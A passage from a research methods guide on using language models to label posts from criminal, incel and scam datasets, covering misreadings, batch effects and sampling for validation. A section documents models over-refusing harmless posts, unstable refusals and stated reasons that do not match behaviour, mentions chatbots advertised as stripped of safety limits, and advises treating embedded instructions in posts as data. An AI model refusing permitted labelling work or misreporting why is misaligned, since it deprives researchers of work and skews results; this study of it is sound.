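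Even the merged category gave a distorted view of the forums. The prompt had asked about vibe coding, so the model picked out threads about that and left out kinds of AI use that were much more common in random samples. The threads it picked were also longer and more detailed than average. Hughes and colleagues noticed this only because they had also read threads chosen at random and by topic.

GPT-4 had an easier task in *DarkGram* (Saha Roy, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2024), a study of 339 Telegram channels that share stolen logins, pirated films and software, and hacking tools. BERT, a smaller language model that the researchers trained on posts they had labelled by hand, picked out the criminal posts. GPT-4 then sorted 11,800 posts about pirated software by type of program, such as games or photo editors. The coders checked 1,000 of its answers and accepted 994. They could see the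 answers as they checked, which favours the model, but a program's type is usually clear from its name. About a third of the posts contained only a file, with no description.

In the same study, two coders read all 2,541 posts from channels that share hacking tools and sorted them into categories such as phishing and malware. Saha Roy and colleagues then used GPT-4 "to confirm the categorization". They describe this step in part of a sentence and give no agreement figure, so readers can't tell whether GPT-4 saw the coders' categories, how often it disagreed or what happened when it did. The coders' reading of every post is good evidence for the categories, and the GPT-4 check adds almost nothing to it.

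### Why models misread these posts

After checking the labels, Clairoux-Trépanier and colleagues looked for the causes of GPT-3.5's errors. Their examples and later researchers' prompts show which problems a better model could solve.

#### Past events read as current ones

People on criminal forums often discuss arrests, and models can mistake these conversations for sales. GPT-3.5 did so in two cases. In one, a user passed on the story of a police officer caught selling fake certificates for $9,000 each. In the other, a user reported that US prosecutors had charged a Russian man with selling access to company networks, at prices starting from $3,000. Both conversations mention a seller, a product and a price, but the person posting isn't selling anything. Errors like these inflate the count of sales on a forum, especially in the weeks after a well-publicised arrest.

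Hoheisel and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the earlier study, told GPT-4.1 to ignore reposted news and opinions about crimes committed by outsiders. The rule is sensible, but they didn't measure its effect separately, so it isn't clear how much it helped.

Tense may also have caused the opposite error. In one conversation, a user announced that an item had been sold. GPT-3.5 didn't code this as a sale, perhaps because the instruction, "An actor is selling something," was in the present tense. The researchers themselves were unsure how to code it. The model was right only if the study counts current offers rather than all sales, which the codebook has to specify.

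#### Interest read as a sale

GPT-3.5 missed the sales code in only 2 conversations but wrongly applied it to 25. The researchers trace these errors to conversations where people expressed interest in a deal or talked about the trade in general. On the electronics forum, this would be like coding "Anyone got an old phone for £50?" as a listing.

The mistake matters most when a study compares supply with demand. If ten people ask for stolen logins and one person offers them, a model that codes all eleven posts as sales makes a shortage look like an oversupply. Separate codes for offers, requests and general talk would require the model to distinguish between them and show the researcher where it has trouble doing so.

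#### Vague terms

The codes for large organisations and critical infrastructure had no definitions, and for both GPT-3.5 missed far more conversations than it wrongly flagged. For large organisations, it missed 30 and wrongly flagged 6. It recognised household names such as Apple, Netflix and Microsoft but overlooked organisations that a coder might have to look up. For geopolitics, it flagged too many conversations, tending to include any that mentioned a country.

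One conversation shows how much a definition can matter. A user was selling details of a flaw in the Peruvian military's document system. GPT-3.5 included "critical infrastructure" in its list of the industries involved, but returned "no" when asked whether critical infrastructure was a target. The question about industries came with a definition of critical infrastructure that included the military, while the yes-or-no question came without one.

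Clairoux-Trépanier and colleagues see some benefit in leaving a term open to the model's interpretation, because the model still finds the well-known cases. That may be enough for an analyst who wants a few leads, but it will bias a count. The model will keep missing small hospitals and regional power companies while finding famous names, so criminals will appear to prefer famous targets.

#### Technical work that looks lawful

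Running a server, building a website and fixing a script look much the same whether the customer is a bakery or a fraud ring. Hoheisel and colleagues created the grey category for this reason, and it became their largest, with 49,278 posts. Many of these may be entirely innocent, while others may come from people who know to keep their posts vague, and it is often impossible to tell them apart from the text.

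The line between grey and crime-related also depends on small choices in the prompt. The prompt classed posts that buy, sell or share accounts and login details as "grey", even though other people's login details are often stolen. It classed cracked software as "crime-related". One published example of a crime-related post gives away accounts that the poster calls "cracked", while an example of a grey post asks for unused game accounts, so a single word may decide the label. The model also had to choose the less severe category when in doubt, unless there was a direct sign of criminal intent. These rules are reasonable, but a stricter rule on accounts could move many threads from grey to crime-related.

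Human coders can misapply a technical category too. A user on one of the three forums advertised a tool for secretly controlling another person's computer through a web browser. GPT-3.5 didn't code the post as a sale of initial access, and the coders counted this as an error they couldn't explain. But the instruction was about selling access to an organisation's network. The seller was offering a tool, not access to a particular network, so the model's answer was defensible.

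#### Missing context

GPT-3.5 coded each thread one day at a time. The script also sent it the title of a new thread, or a summary of the earlier posts in an older one, but the model still sometimes missed what a thread was about. In one case, a user spent many days selling a database of Telegram chats and channels. A message from one of those days contained no useful information by itself, so the model answered no to almost every question. In another case, a user wanted to buy data, preferably from Israel. The model coded no attack on critical infrastructure, although the thread was titled "Buy GOV access". Splitting threads by day can also inflate a count, since one sale discussed on five days may be counted five times.

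Even a more capable model can't use a post's title if the script doesn't send it. Hoheisel and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the title, the name of the sub-forum and a summary of the replies along with each opening post. This probably prevented many errors, but including the replies created a new risk, because the study is about what posters disclose and replies contain what other people say about them. If three users accuse a seller of dealing in stolen accounts, the model may label the opening post as crime-related even if the seller admitted nothing in it.

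Hughes and colleagues sent the model the whole thread, which solves the problem of missing titles, but the model then has to work out which of many writers the code refers to. Another option is to mark one post for coding and supply the rest of the thread as background.

### Violence in plain words and in hints

Some posts are hard to code even with the full context, because the writer hints at the meaning. Matter, Schirmer and colleagues studied incels.is, the largest forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, in *Investigating the increase of violent speech in Incel communities* (2024). Two people coded 3,028 posts as non-violent, explicitly violent or implicitly violent. Explicit violence includes open threats and wishes for someone to be hurt. Implicit violence relies on sarcasm, ambiguity or allusion, such as a remark that a thin man looks as if he has just left a concentration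 camp.

The two human coders agreed with a kappa of 0.65 according to the abstract and 0.69 according to the results section. GPT-4's best kappas were 0.54 with one coder and 0.62 with the other, and GPT-3.5 reached only about 0.40 with either. So GPT-4 was somewhat worse than a second human coder, on a task that people also found difficult.

The published scores don't separate the two kinds of violence, but they suggest that the model was weaker on the implicit kind. GPT-4's best F1 scores against the two coders were 0.76 and 0.84 when each category was weighted by its size, but 0.63 and 0.67 when all three categories counted equally. This drop means the model did worse on rare categories, and implicit violence was the rarest.

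Better evidence comes from an accident of cost. To save money, the researchers sent GPT-4 many posts in one request, and they tried several batch sizes. An earlier version of the study, *Close to Human-Level Agreement* (2024), gives the share of posts that received each label:

| Posts per request | Non-violent | Explicitly violent | Implicitly violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 28% | 14% |
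| 20 | 62% | 26% | 12% |
| 50 | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| 100 | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| 200 | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Human coders, average | 70% | 22% | 7% |

The posts were the same in every row. With 200 posts in a request, GPT-4 found more than half as many openly violent posts as it did with 10, but only about a seventh as many hints. When a model has to read a lot at once, its ability to notice innuendo seems to drop much more than its ability to notice threats.

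The researchers chose 50 posts per request for the full set because the overall split then matched the human one most closely. They describe batch size as a useful way to adjust how sensitive the model is. This is risky because matching the totals doesn't mean labelling the same posts, and at 50 per request the kappas with the two coders were 0.52 and 0.61. Batching posts to save money also changes the mix of labels. In batches of 10, a third of the violent posts were labelled as hints, compared with a ninth in batches of 200. A study of whether open or veiled threats are more common on the forum would therefore get results that depended partly on batch size.

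The final counts were unstable too. The share of violent posts was about 15% in the earlier version (9% explicit, 6% implicit) and 22% in the published version (18% explicit, 4% implicit). Both versions used the same copy of the forum and GPT-4 with 50 posts per request, so the forum's users can't have caused the difference. In the sample that people coded, the share was about 29%. A prevalence estimate can be corrected for known errors only if the error rates hold for the full set, and these figures give reason to doubt that they do.

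Telling GPT-4 that the posts came from an incel forum improved its labels considerably, because a post's meaning can depend on where it appears. For example, the researchers coded "The world would be better off without men" as violence directed at oneself. On most websites the sentence would be an insult to other people, but on a forum of men who despise themselves it may hint at self-harm.

### Slang, euphemisms and dog whistles

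Closed groups develop their own vocabulary. Some of it is slang, which saves time and shows who belongs. Euphemisms replace a damaging word with a mild one. Dog whistles are phrases that sound innocent to outsiders but carry a second, usually hostile, meaning for insiders.

Models can be surprisingly good at recognising slang. Incels call women "foids", short for "feminine humanoids", and use the initials of a man who carried out an attack in 2014 as a verb meaning to carry out a similar attack. Matter and colleagues found that GPT-4 recognised such terms very well, and they suggest that its training data included them. They give no separate score for slang, so this is only an impression, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, a model is likely to struggle with a term that a small private forum invented last month, because the term won't be in its training data. A study that covers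 several years may therefore find fewer veiled threats in recent posts because the model doesn't know the newer words.

Noticing a coded phrase is harder than explaining one. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of whether models can identify and decode the in-group language of extremists, summarises a 2023 test in which researchers gave a model entries from a glossary of dog whistles and asked for the hidden meanings. The answers improved when the prompt explained what a dog whistle was. But by asking for hidden meanings, the researchers had already revealed that the phrases were coded. A model that codes a forum gets thousands of ordinary posts with no such hint. *IYKYK* itself relied on experts to decide whether a word belonged to a group's private language, and gave them examples of the word in use.

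A newer paper, *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), tests whether models can detect coded language in Chinese online reviews, such as the disguised complaint in its title. The models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, and the prompt defined coded language and gave examples. No model was best on every measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews but also raised more false alarms, Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance between finding coded reviews and avoiding false alarms.

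The choice between those models depends on the study. If people will read every flagged post, high recall is worth some wasted reading. If the flagged posts are counted without review, false alarms can outnumber the true cases in a rare category. Restaurant reviewers disguise their words for different reasons than drug dealers do, so the ranking may not hold on a criminal forum.

In *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums*, Bossi, Saccani and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to talk to forum users, with a model as a final filter for messages that break its rules. When they rewrote rule-breaking messages in forum slang, the filter still caught 85.6% of them, and they describe the missed ones as borderline. This small piece of evidence is encouraging, but the slang came from the researchers' own system, and real users may write less predictably.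 Bossi and colleagues also warn that useful information on these forums is rarely explicit and tends to be scattered through fragments of informal talk.

Researchers are still working out how to classify the ways people hide meaning. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) proposes one taxonomy for detection by language models. A codebook doesn't need a full taxonomy and can instead include a glossary of the terms coders have come across, with dates and an example of each in use. Both the human coders and the model should get this glossary.

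The glossary matters as much for the human coders as for the model. If neither the coder nor the model recognizes a phrase as a threat, both will label the post harmless, so someone who knows the community has to read a random sample of the posts that both labeled harmless.

### Irony, boasting and lies

Models can misread irony on any forum. Haman's test showed that many models miss sarcasm, although the best ones rarely do. On a criminal forum, a model with this weakness can mistake a joke for a confession. It can also miss a real threat presented as a joke, and people who know the writer may be the only ones who can tell that the threat is serious.

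Boasts and lies are different, because the model can understand every word and still give a misleading label. If an offender claims to have robbed a bank, it is correct to code the post as a claim of bank robbery. The researcher makes a mistake if they then count the post as a robbery.

In *DarkGram*, Saha Roy and colleagues ran the links and files from the Telegram channels through security scanners and found that 28% of the links led to phishing attacks and 38% of the program files contained malware. A post that offers free software may therefore be an attack on whoever downloads it. GPT-4 could sort those posts by type of program almost perfectly and still not detect the attack, because the evidence was in the file rather than the text.

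Some of the boasts were true. The researchers reported the stolen logins advertised on the channels to email providers, domain providers and other online services. Many of the logins were real, as confirmed by 15 of the 32 email providers, 6 of the 11 domain providers and 11 of the 24 other services. The rest may have found nothing or may not have replied, so we can't tell from these figures how many sellers were lying. Outside checks like this can help establish whether a claim is true, which neither people nor models can do just by rereading the posts.

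Advertising causes similar trouble. Hughes and colleagues found many posts promoting "Dark AI", chatbots supposedly stripped of their safety limits and trained for crime, but very little discussion of whether these products were useful. Even if a model labels the advertisements correctly, a researcher who treats each one as a working product will get a false picture of criminal technology.

The largest recent test of deception comes from the side of its targets. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, collected 2,742 messages from Reddit, image searches and paid volunteers. They labelled each one as a scam, clean or uncertain, where "uncertain" meant that even an expert couldn't decide without more information, such as the sender's address. They tested nine models, all of them old by 2026, and the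 best overall score was about 65%. With a short prompt, OpenAI's models found these shares of each group:

| Model | Scams found | Clean messages found | Uncertain messages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83% | 11% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 33% | 42% |
| o1 | 92% | 58% | 23% |

The models were good at spotting scams but did poorly on messages with other labels. About a third of the messages that o1 called scams had a different reference label. This may partly reflect a general tendency to flag anything that sounds suspicious. But o1 also gave a definite label to most of the messages that the experts considered undecidable, which is worse for research than labelling them "uncertain". Adding a list of common signs of a scam to the prompt made GPT-4 Turbo more decisive, including about messages that no one could judge from the text. It recognised 57% of the clean messages instead of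 11%, but the share of uncertain messages it recognised fell from 53% to 21%.

The reference labels may also be wrong. Topcuoglu and colleagues asked paid volunteers for screenshots of legitimate messages, but labelled 279 of the 857 they received, about a third, as scams. Either the volunteers were fooled by scams or ignored the request, or the labellers were too suspicious, and the text of the messages isn't enough to tell which.

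The safest codebook for criminal posts describes what the author claims and keeps that separate from what happened. On the electronics forum, a dishonest seller could invent a story about being cheated by a rival. A careful human and a good model would both code it as a victim report, which would be correct under the definition. The study could then report how many people said they had lost money, but it would need payment records, police reports or another outside source to establish how many had. Hoheisel and colleagues had no evidence linking posts to actual crimes or convictions, so they measured disclosure and left open how many of the silent users were also offenders.

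## When does a model react to a post instead of classifying it?

AI companies train their models not to help with violence, hatred or crime, and many also run filters that screen requests and answers. Harmful posts can trigger these safety measures even when a researcher only asks the model to label them. The model may refuse to give a label, or the provider's filter may block the request before the model receives it. The model may also give a label but lean towards or away from the harmful one, which is harder to notice because no labels are missing from the data.

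### What missing labels do to a count

Suppose 10% of a forum's 10,000 posts are violent, and the model returns no label for 10% of the violent posts and 1% of the others.

| | Violent | Other | Total | Share violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 10.0% |
| Posts without a label | 100 | 90 | 190 | 52.6% |
| Posts with a label | 900 | 8,910 | 9,810 | 9.2% |

The 1.9% of posts with no label lower the measured share of violent posts from 10% to 9.2%, even if every label is right, because more than half of them are violent. Statisticians call such data "not missing at random", because a post's chance of going missing depends on what its label would have been. Coding more posts doesn't help, since a forum ten times as large would also give 9.2%.

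The general formula is:

> measured share = p(1 − v) / (p(1 − v) + (1 − p)(1 − o))

Here *p* is the true share of violent posts, and *v* and *o* are the shares of violent and other posts that get no label. If *v* and *o* are equal, the measured share is correct, however many posts are missing. A model that leaves 10% of both kinds of post unlabeled therefore distorts the measured share less than one that leaves 10% of violent posts and 1% of other posts unlabeled.

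Missing labels can also create a false trend. If a researcher codes last year's posts with a model that never refuses and this year's with the model above, violence will seem to have fallen by 8% even if nothing on the forum has changed.

Recall can also look too high. Suppose a forum has 1,000 violent posts, and the model classifies 900 of them, 810 correctly. Its recall is 90% if the unclassified posts are left out, but 81% on the whole forum.

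### How often models refuse to label posts

Published refusal rates for labelling range from zero to more than half of the harmful items, depending on the model and the material. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to label hate in 1,178 posts that each combined an image with text. GPT-5 refused 261 of them (22%) when it had to choose a type of hate. None of the other eight models, which included GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused more than four.

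GPT-5 refused 152 of the 462 hateful posts (33%) and 109 of the 716 non-hateful posts (15%). All but one of those 109 contained a text or image that was hateful by itself but not in context, for example because the writer was condemning it. GPT-5 seems to have reacted to the hateful part rather than to the meaning of the whole post. Such refusals could exclude many relevant posts from a study of people who quote hate speech to criticise it.

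The result of such a study would depend heavily on how the researcher handled the refusals. The figures below assume that GPT-5 correctly labelled every post it answered.

| Treatment of the 261 refusals | Measured share of hateful posts |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 33.8% |
| Count them as not hateful | 26.3% |
| Count them as hateful | 48.5% |
| Have people code them correctly | 39.2% |

Researchers sometimes treat refusals as labels. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) counted all 144 of the model's refusals as "hateful", assuming that the safety filter reacts to hate. That rule would have mislabeled 42% of GPT-5's refusals. A script that records every answer other than "1" as 0 can also count refusals as not hateful without anyone noticing.

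Newer models can also refuse harmful items more often than harmless ones. In *BioFirewall* (2026), models screened 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 of the stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Companies guard against biological misuse especially closely, so models would probably refuse forum posts much less often.

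In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) lost little data when they used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to label ordinary news comments. They left out 198 threads, about 1.4%, because Sonnet had answered at least one comment without choosing any of the options. Human raters had called 9% of the comments in those threads toxic, compared with 7.5% in the remaining threads. We can't tell how many of these failures were refusals, but the difference is in the direction we would expect if some were.

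A model that codes better may also refuse more often. In *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*, GPT-4.1's ratings of videos agreed with human ratings better than GPT-4 Turbo's did. But GPT-4.1 refused to rate sexual scenes, while GPT-4 Turbo rated every video. The deepfake marketplace study described earlier also encountered refusals with explicit images.

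#### Harmful text inside a harmless task

Models often do a harmless task even when the text is harmful. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,357 harmful passages with ordinary instructions, such as to translate or summarise them. Averaged over nine tasks, GPT-5.2 produced harmful output 36% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 39%, compared with 4% for Llama 3. For translation, the average across all the models was 51%.

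Chu and colleagues see this as a safety failure, since a professional translator might refuse such work. It is mildly encouraging for a researcher who needs labels, but Chu and colleagues didn't test labelling, and they measured harmful output rather than refusals. A model can do the task without producing anything harmful, for example by summarising a hateful passage in neutral words.

The results also varied by topic. On average, a passage of graphic violence led to harmful output in 4.8 of the nine tasks, compared with 0.9 for a hateful passage. If refusals explain part of this gap, a study that compares hate with violence could lose more hateful posts than violent ones.

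The wording of the instructions mattered too. In one test, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced harmful translations of all 94 hateful passages, but of only 28% when the prompt told it to do a safety check first. A codebook question such as "Is this post hateful?" also draws attention to the harm, so it might cause more refusals than a neutral task would, though Chu and colleagues didn't test this.

Refusal rates from writing tasks are a poor guide to how often models will refuse to label posts. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), nine models refused between about 3% and 33% of requests to rewrite offensive posts without the offence. They refused most often on a dataset whose posts name many social groups. A model labelling those posts may only have to output a single digit, rather than new text about those groups.

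#### Refusals change over time

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek refused about 31% of pages on topics sensitive in China, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5, so a model's country of origin can matter in a study of political posts.

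Some of the changes were unannounced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one topic, Israel's global image, rose from 20% to 60%. Each topic had only about ten pages, so the increase may have been about four pages.

The evidence on abortion is stronger because Dai and colleagues repeated the requests. GPT-4.1 had begun refusing the page "Abortion". In 100 more attempts, it openly refused 88 times and avoided the task in the other 12. It also refused a page on anti-abortion movements in 75 of 100 attempts, although it had never refused that page in the regular checks. One successful request therefore doesn't show that a model will label similar posts reliably.

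The reasons models give for refusing are unreliable too. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, including one for a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, yet the model repeated longer pages more than 380 times. Asking a model in advance what it will refuse doesn't help much either. Mittal (2026) found in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* that GPT-4.1's behaviour matched its stated rules only about 55% of the time.

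Repeating a long page is quite different from labelling a post, so the 3.9% and 1.2% don't carry over to coding, though the instability may well. A researcher can limit its effect by labelling the posts in random order, which spreads any change in refusals about equally across the years. If the posts are labelled year by year, a change halfway through will make the later years look different.

### Filters that act before the model

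A provider's filter is usually a separate program, so it may block a post before it reaches a model that would have labelled it. Microsoft says the filter for models on its Azure cloud service checks the prompt and the answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rates the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. Varshney (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, explains that the filter blocks text rated medium or high by default. Customers can change these thresholds.

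Microsoft's examples of medium severity include a claim that old people should not be hired and a message telling someone to kill themselves. A study of prejudice or bullying would collect posts like these. Microsoft tested these filters in only eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others, so in a multilingual study they could remove more posts in one language than in another.

*Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, an early GPT-4 study, labelled 200 clinical notes through Azure. The filter blocked 3 of them, and the researchers excluded those notes. Losing 1.5% of the notes probably made little difference, but a study of a forum full of threats could lose a much larger share of its posts.

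Sending several posts in one request makes the losses worse, because when the filter blocks a request, the harmless posts in it are lost too. If 1% of posts trigger the filter and the researcher sends 50 posts at a time, about 40% of the requests will contain at least one such post. The script should resubmit the posts from blocked requests one by one.

A filter can also pass a request to a different model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a safeguard sent requests that seemed to involve cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered 500 health questions, and the safeguard redirected 243 (49%). Anthropic had said the safeguard affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure covered all uses.

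The tests didn't include forum posts, but posts about hacking could easily set off a cybersecurity filter. One model would then label the posts the filter flags and another would label the rest, so any difference between the models would look like a difference between the posts. The researcher needs to record which model produced each label.

### Labels that lean one way

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested whether models avoid or overuse socially sensitive labels. The test covered three small open models, Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on six tasks with tweets that people had already coded. Each model has about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. These are the results for the two tasks with a harmful label:

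| Task | Model | Harmful tweets missed | Other tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 73% | 3% |
| | Mistral | 31% | 17% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 26% | 18% |
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 32% | 24% |
| | Mistral | 5% | 60% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 7% | 53% |

A researcher using Zephyr would conclude that offensive language was rare, while one using Mistral would find hate speech in 75% of tweets when the true share was 43%.

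Zephyr labelled 43.0% of the 500 tweets as hate speech, which was exactly the right share, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed about 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 of the other 285. About a third of the tweets it labelled as hate speech were not hateful, and an analysis of who wrote the labelled tweets or whom they attacked would include those mistakes.

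The match also depends on how common hate speech is. If Zephyr's error rates stayed the same, it would label 26% of posts as hate speech on a forum where the true share was 5%, and 55% where the true share was 70%. A correct total on one set of posts therefore doesn't show that the total will be correct on another.

Models can also overuse the label for no stance, as all three did on a set of tweets about abortion. In that set, 67.5% of the tweets opposed abortion, but Zephyr labelled only 28% as opposed and the other two models 44%. These results would make the debate look milder than it was.

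Kotte tried four prompts, and none fixed the problem in all three models. Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion ranged from 37% with a prompt that stressed safety to 54% with one that let it reason before answering. Safety training may explain some of the leaning, but the models also differ in design and training data. Kotte doesn't claim to have found the cause, and warns that the error rates may not apply to larger models.

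Yue and Vance ran a similar test on larger, current models, using 1.25 million comments from news sites. Crowd workers had labeled 7.6% of the comments toxic, while Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled 22% toxic. On a smaller sample, Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled 27% toxic. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models Kotte tested, labeled 57% toxic, so the newer models came much closer to the crowd workers' figure but were still far above it. Even if Haiku had caught every comment the crowd workers labeled toxic, about two-thirds of the comments it flagged would be ones they had labeled non-toxic.

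Part of the gap may come from a difference in standards, because a comment counted as toxic only if at least half of its raters said so. But that difference can't explain why Haiku flagged more comments containing the word "you". It labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the raters called non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

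On the electronics forum, buyers and sellers address each other all the time, so a model with this tendency might label ordinary haggling as hostile. Yue and Vance don't show that safety training causes the tendency. Their test mostly covered hostile language, so it also provides little evidence about whether current models overuse codes such as fraud or drug dealing.

### Keeping these reactions out of the data

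Posts can also contain text addressed to the model, which may change the label it gives. The script should therefore treat every post as data. Researchers can have it mark where each post begins and ends, and can state in the prompt that nothing between the marks is an instruction. The model shouldn't have access to tools or files, since it only needs to return a label.

Researchers should log every request and the full response, even if it produces no label. A useful log separates valid labels, refusals, blocked requests, unreadable answers and labels from a substitute model. Some refusals arrive as error codes instead of text, as Dai and colleagues found with GPT-5, so a script that skips errors will lose them. Sun and colleagues resubmitted requests that had failed for technical reasons, such as badly formatted answers, to count refusals separately.

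Searching for phrases such as "I can't" is a poor way to find refusals. The search in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) at first missed some because the model had used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a phrase search matched the majority verdict of human judges only 80% of the time and overcounted refusals. Non-answers are easier to detect in coding tasks because only a few answers are allowed. A script can count anything else as a non-answer, and a person can sort out the reasons later.

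People should then code the posts that have no label. In the example at the start of this section, that means 190 posts, or about three hours at a minute each. For a larger set, they can code a random sample of the unlabelled posts and use it to estimate how many of the rest are violent. Coders should know beforehand that these posts are likely to include some of the most disturbing in the study, and they should be free to stop.

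If nobody can read the unlabelled posts, the researcher can still report a range. With 900 posts labelled violent and 190 unlabelled, the true share of violent posts is between 9.0% and 10.9%, provided the other labels are right.

Another option is to send the unlabelled posts to a second model, which can label many of them because models often refuse different things. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 95 of the 500 health questions, but Fable 5's safeguard had redirected only 25 of those. The second model may favour different labels from the first, and it would label mostly difficult posts, so its labels need a separate check against human codes.

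For sensitive material, researchers can run an open model on their own computers, as Hughes and colleagues did with their cybercrime threads. The posts then stay private, no provider's filter blocks them and the model can't change halfway through the study. But a local model still has the tendencies it acquired in training. The three models that Kotte tested can all run locally, and open models were among those that often refused to rewrite offensive posts. A local model therefore needs the same log of non-answers and the same check for leaning as a commercial one.

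## What tests should a model pass before it labels the full set?

Researchers can catch many of these problems by testing the model before they rely on its labels. The tests work best in this order:

1. Have people apply the codebook and revise it until they agree.
2. Set aside a validation sample that nobody uses to write the prompt.
3. Have people and the model code that sample without seeing each other's codes.
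4. Compare the codes separately for each category.
5. Repeat the run, reword the prompt and try a second model.
6. Decide for each category whether to use the model's labels.

If the human coders don't yet agree on what counts as a victim report, the researcher can't tell whether a low score in step 4 is due to the codebook or the model.

### Settle the codebook among people

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* tells researchers to code a small sample by hand first. The sample should be random, because hand-picked difficult posts can't show how often the codebook gives a clear answer on ordinary ones. After people revise the codebook, several models apply it to further posts, and people read the posts on which the models disagree.

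Reading the posts on which models disagree reveals gaps in the codebook faster than reading more random posts, because models tend to disagree on the posts that divide people. The researchers measured disagreement among their 13 models on a scale from 0 (all agree) to 0.5 (evenly split). In the seven studies with higher human agreement, the models' disagreement averaged 0.075 on texts that all three people had coded the same way and 0.250 on the others. The researchers suggest revising the codebook until clearer rules no longer settle the disagreements.

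### Keep the test posts apart from the prompt

A researcher who tests a prompt on the posts used to write it will probably overestimate how well it works. Suppose the researcher tries 20 prompts on the same 100 posts, and each prompt would get 80% of posts right in the long run. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the luckiest prompt will score about 87%. The researcher will choose that prompt, but it will still get 80% of new posts right. Real prompts share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller.

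In *Understanding Scam Trends and Rail Paths from Reddit Self-Disclosure Narratives*, Zhang, Bottarelli and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to code 1,800 posts about scams. They refined the prompt on 50 posts and measured agreement on a separate set of 120.

Copies of a post can still end up in both sets, for example when several victims paste the same message from a scammer. In *I Don't Think It's a Scam*, a study of posts about scams against older people, Wang, Vu and colleagues (2026) removed copies of their test posts from the training data for their smaller models. Researchers should do the same with examples in a prompt.

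If the researcher rewrites the prompt after seeing the validation results, they should test the new prompt on new posts. The test should also use the same settings as the full run, including the model snapshot and the number of posts per request, because changing that number can change the labels.

### How many posts to code

To estimate a share *r* to within *w* either way, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about this many cases:

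> n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / w²

Estimating a recall near 80% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires about 62 posts that truly belong to the category (3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.01).

| Prevalence | Random posts needed | Hours for one coder, at a minute a post |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 310 | 5 |
| 5% | 1,240 | 21 |
| 2% | 3,100 | 52 |
| 0.5% | 12,400 | 207 |

Researchers can reduce this work by having the model label a large set provisionally and then sampling the flagged and unflagged posts separately. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 forum posts contain a threat. The model flags 2,400 posts and is right about 1,600 of them, so its precision is 67% and its recall is 80%. The researcher doesn't know these figures and estimates them from two samples:

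| | All posts | Posts coded | Threats found | Posts each one stands for | Estimated threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,400 | 200 | 134 | 12 | 1,608 |
| Not flagged | 97,600 | 2,450 | 10 | 39.8 | 398 |

The estimated recall is 1,608 / (1,608 + 398), or 80%. Without the weights it would be 134/144, or 93%, because the researcher coded a much larger share of the flagged posts.

About 86 flagged posts are enough to estimate precision to within 10 points, but a random sample would need about 3,600 posts to contain that many. Sampling flagged and unflagged posts separately reduces the number needed for recall only from 3,100 to 2,650, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from missed threats, which are still rare among the unflagged posts.

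To reduce the hand coding further, the researcher has to narrow down where the missed threats are. A second model, or a deliberately broad prompt, might pick out another 7,600 doubtful posts that contain 360 of the 400 missed threats. The researcher could then code 200 flagged posts, 400 doubtful ones and 1,000 of the remaining 90,000. These 1,600 posts would give a margin of error of about 8 points, which is smaller than 3,100 random posts would give.

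The last group is the weak point, because the 1,000 posts will probably contain no threats. Even if they contain none, up to about 0.3% of that group, or 270 posts, could be threats, and recall could be as low as 72%.

### Compare each category separately

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude's kappa with the majority vote of three crowd workers was 0.87 for the type of scam and 0.69 for the channels the scammer used, such as email or bank transfer. A reader can therefore trust the study's counts of scam types more than its account of how the scams unfolded.

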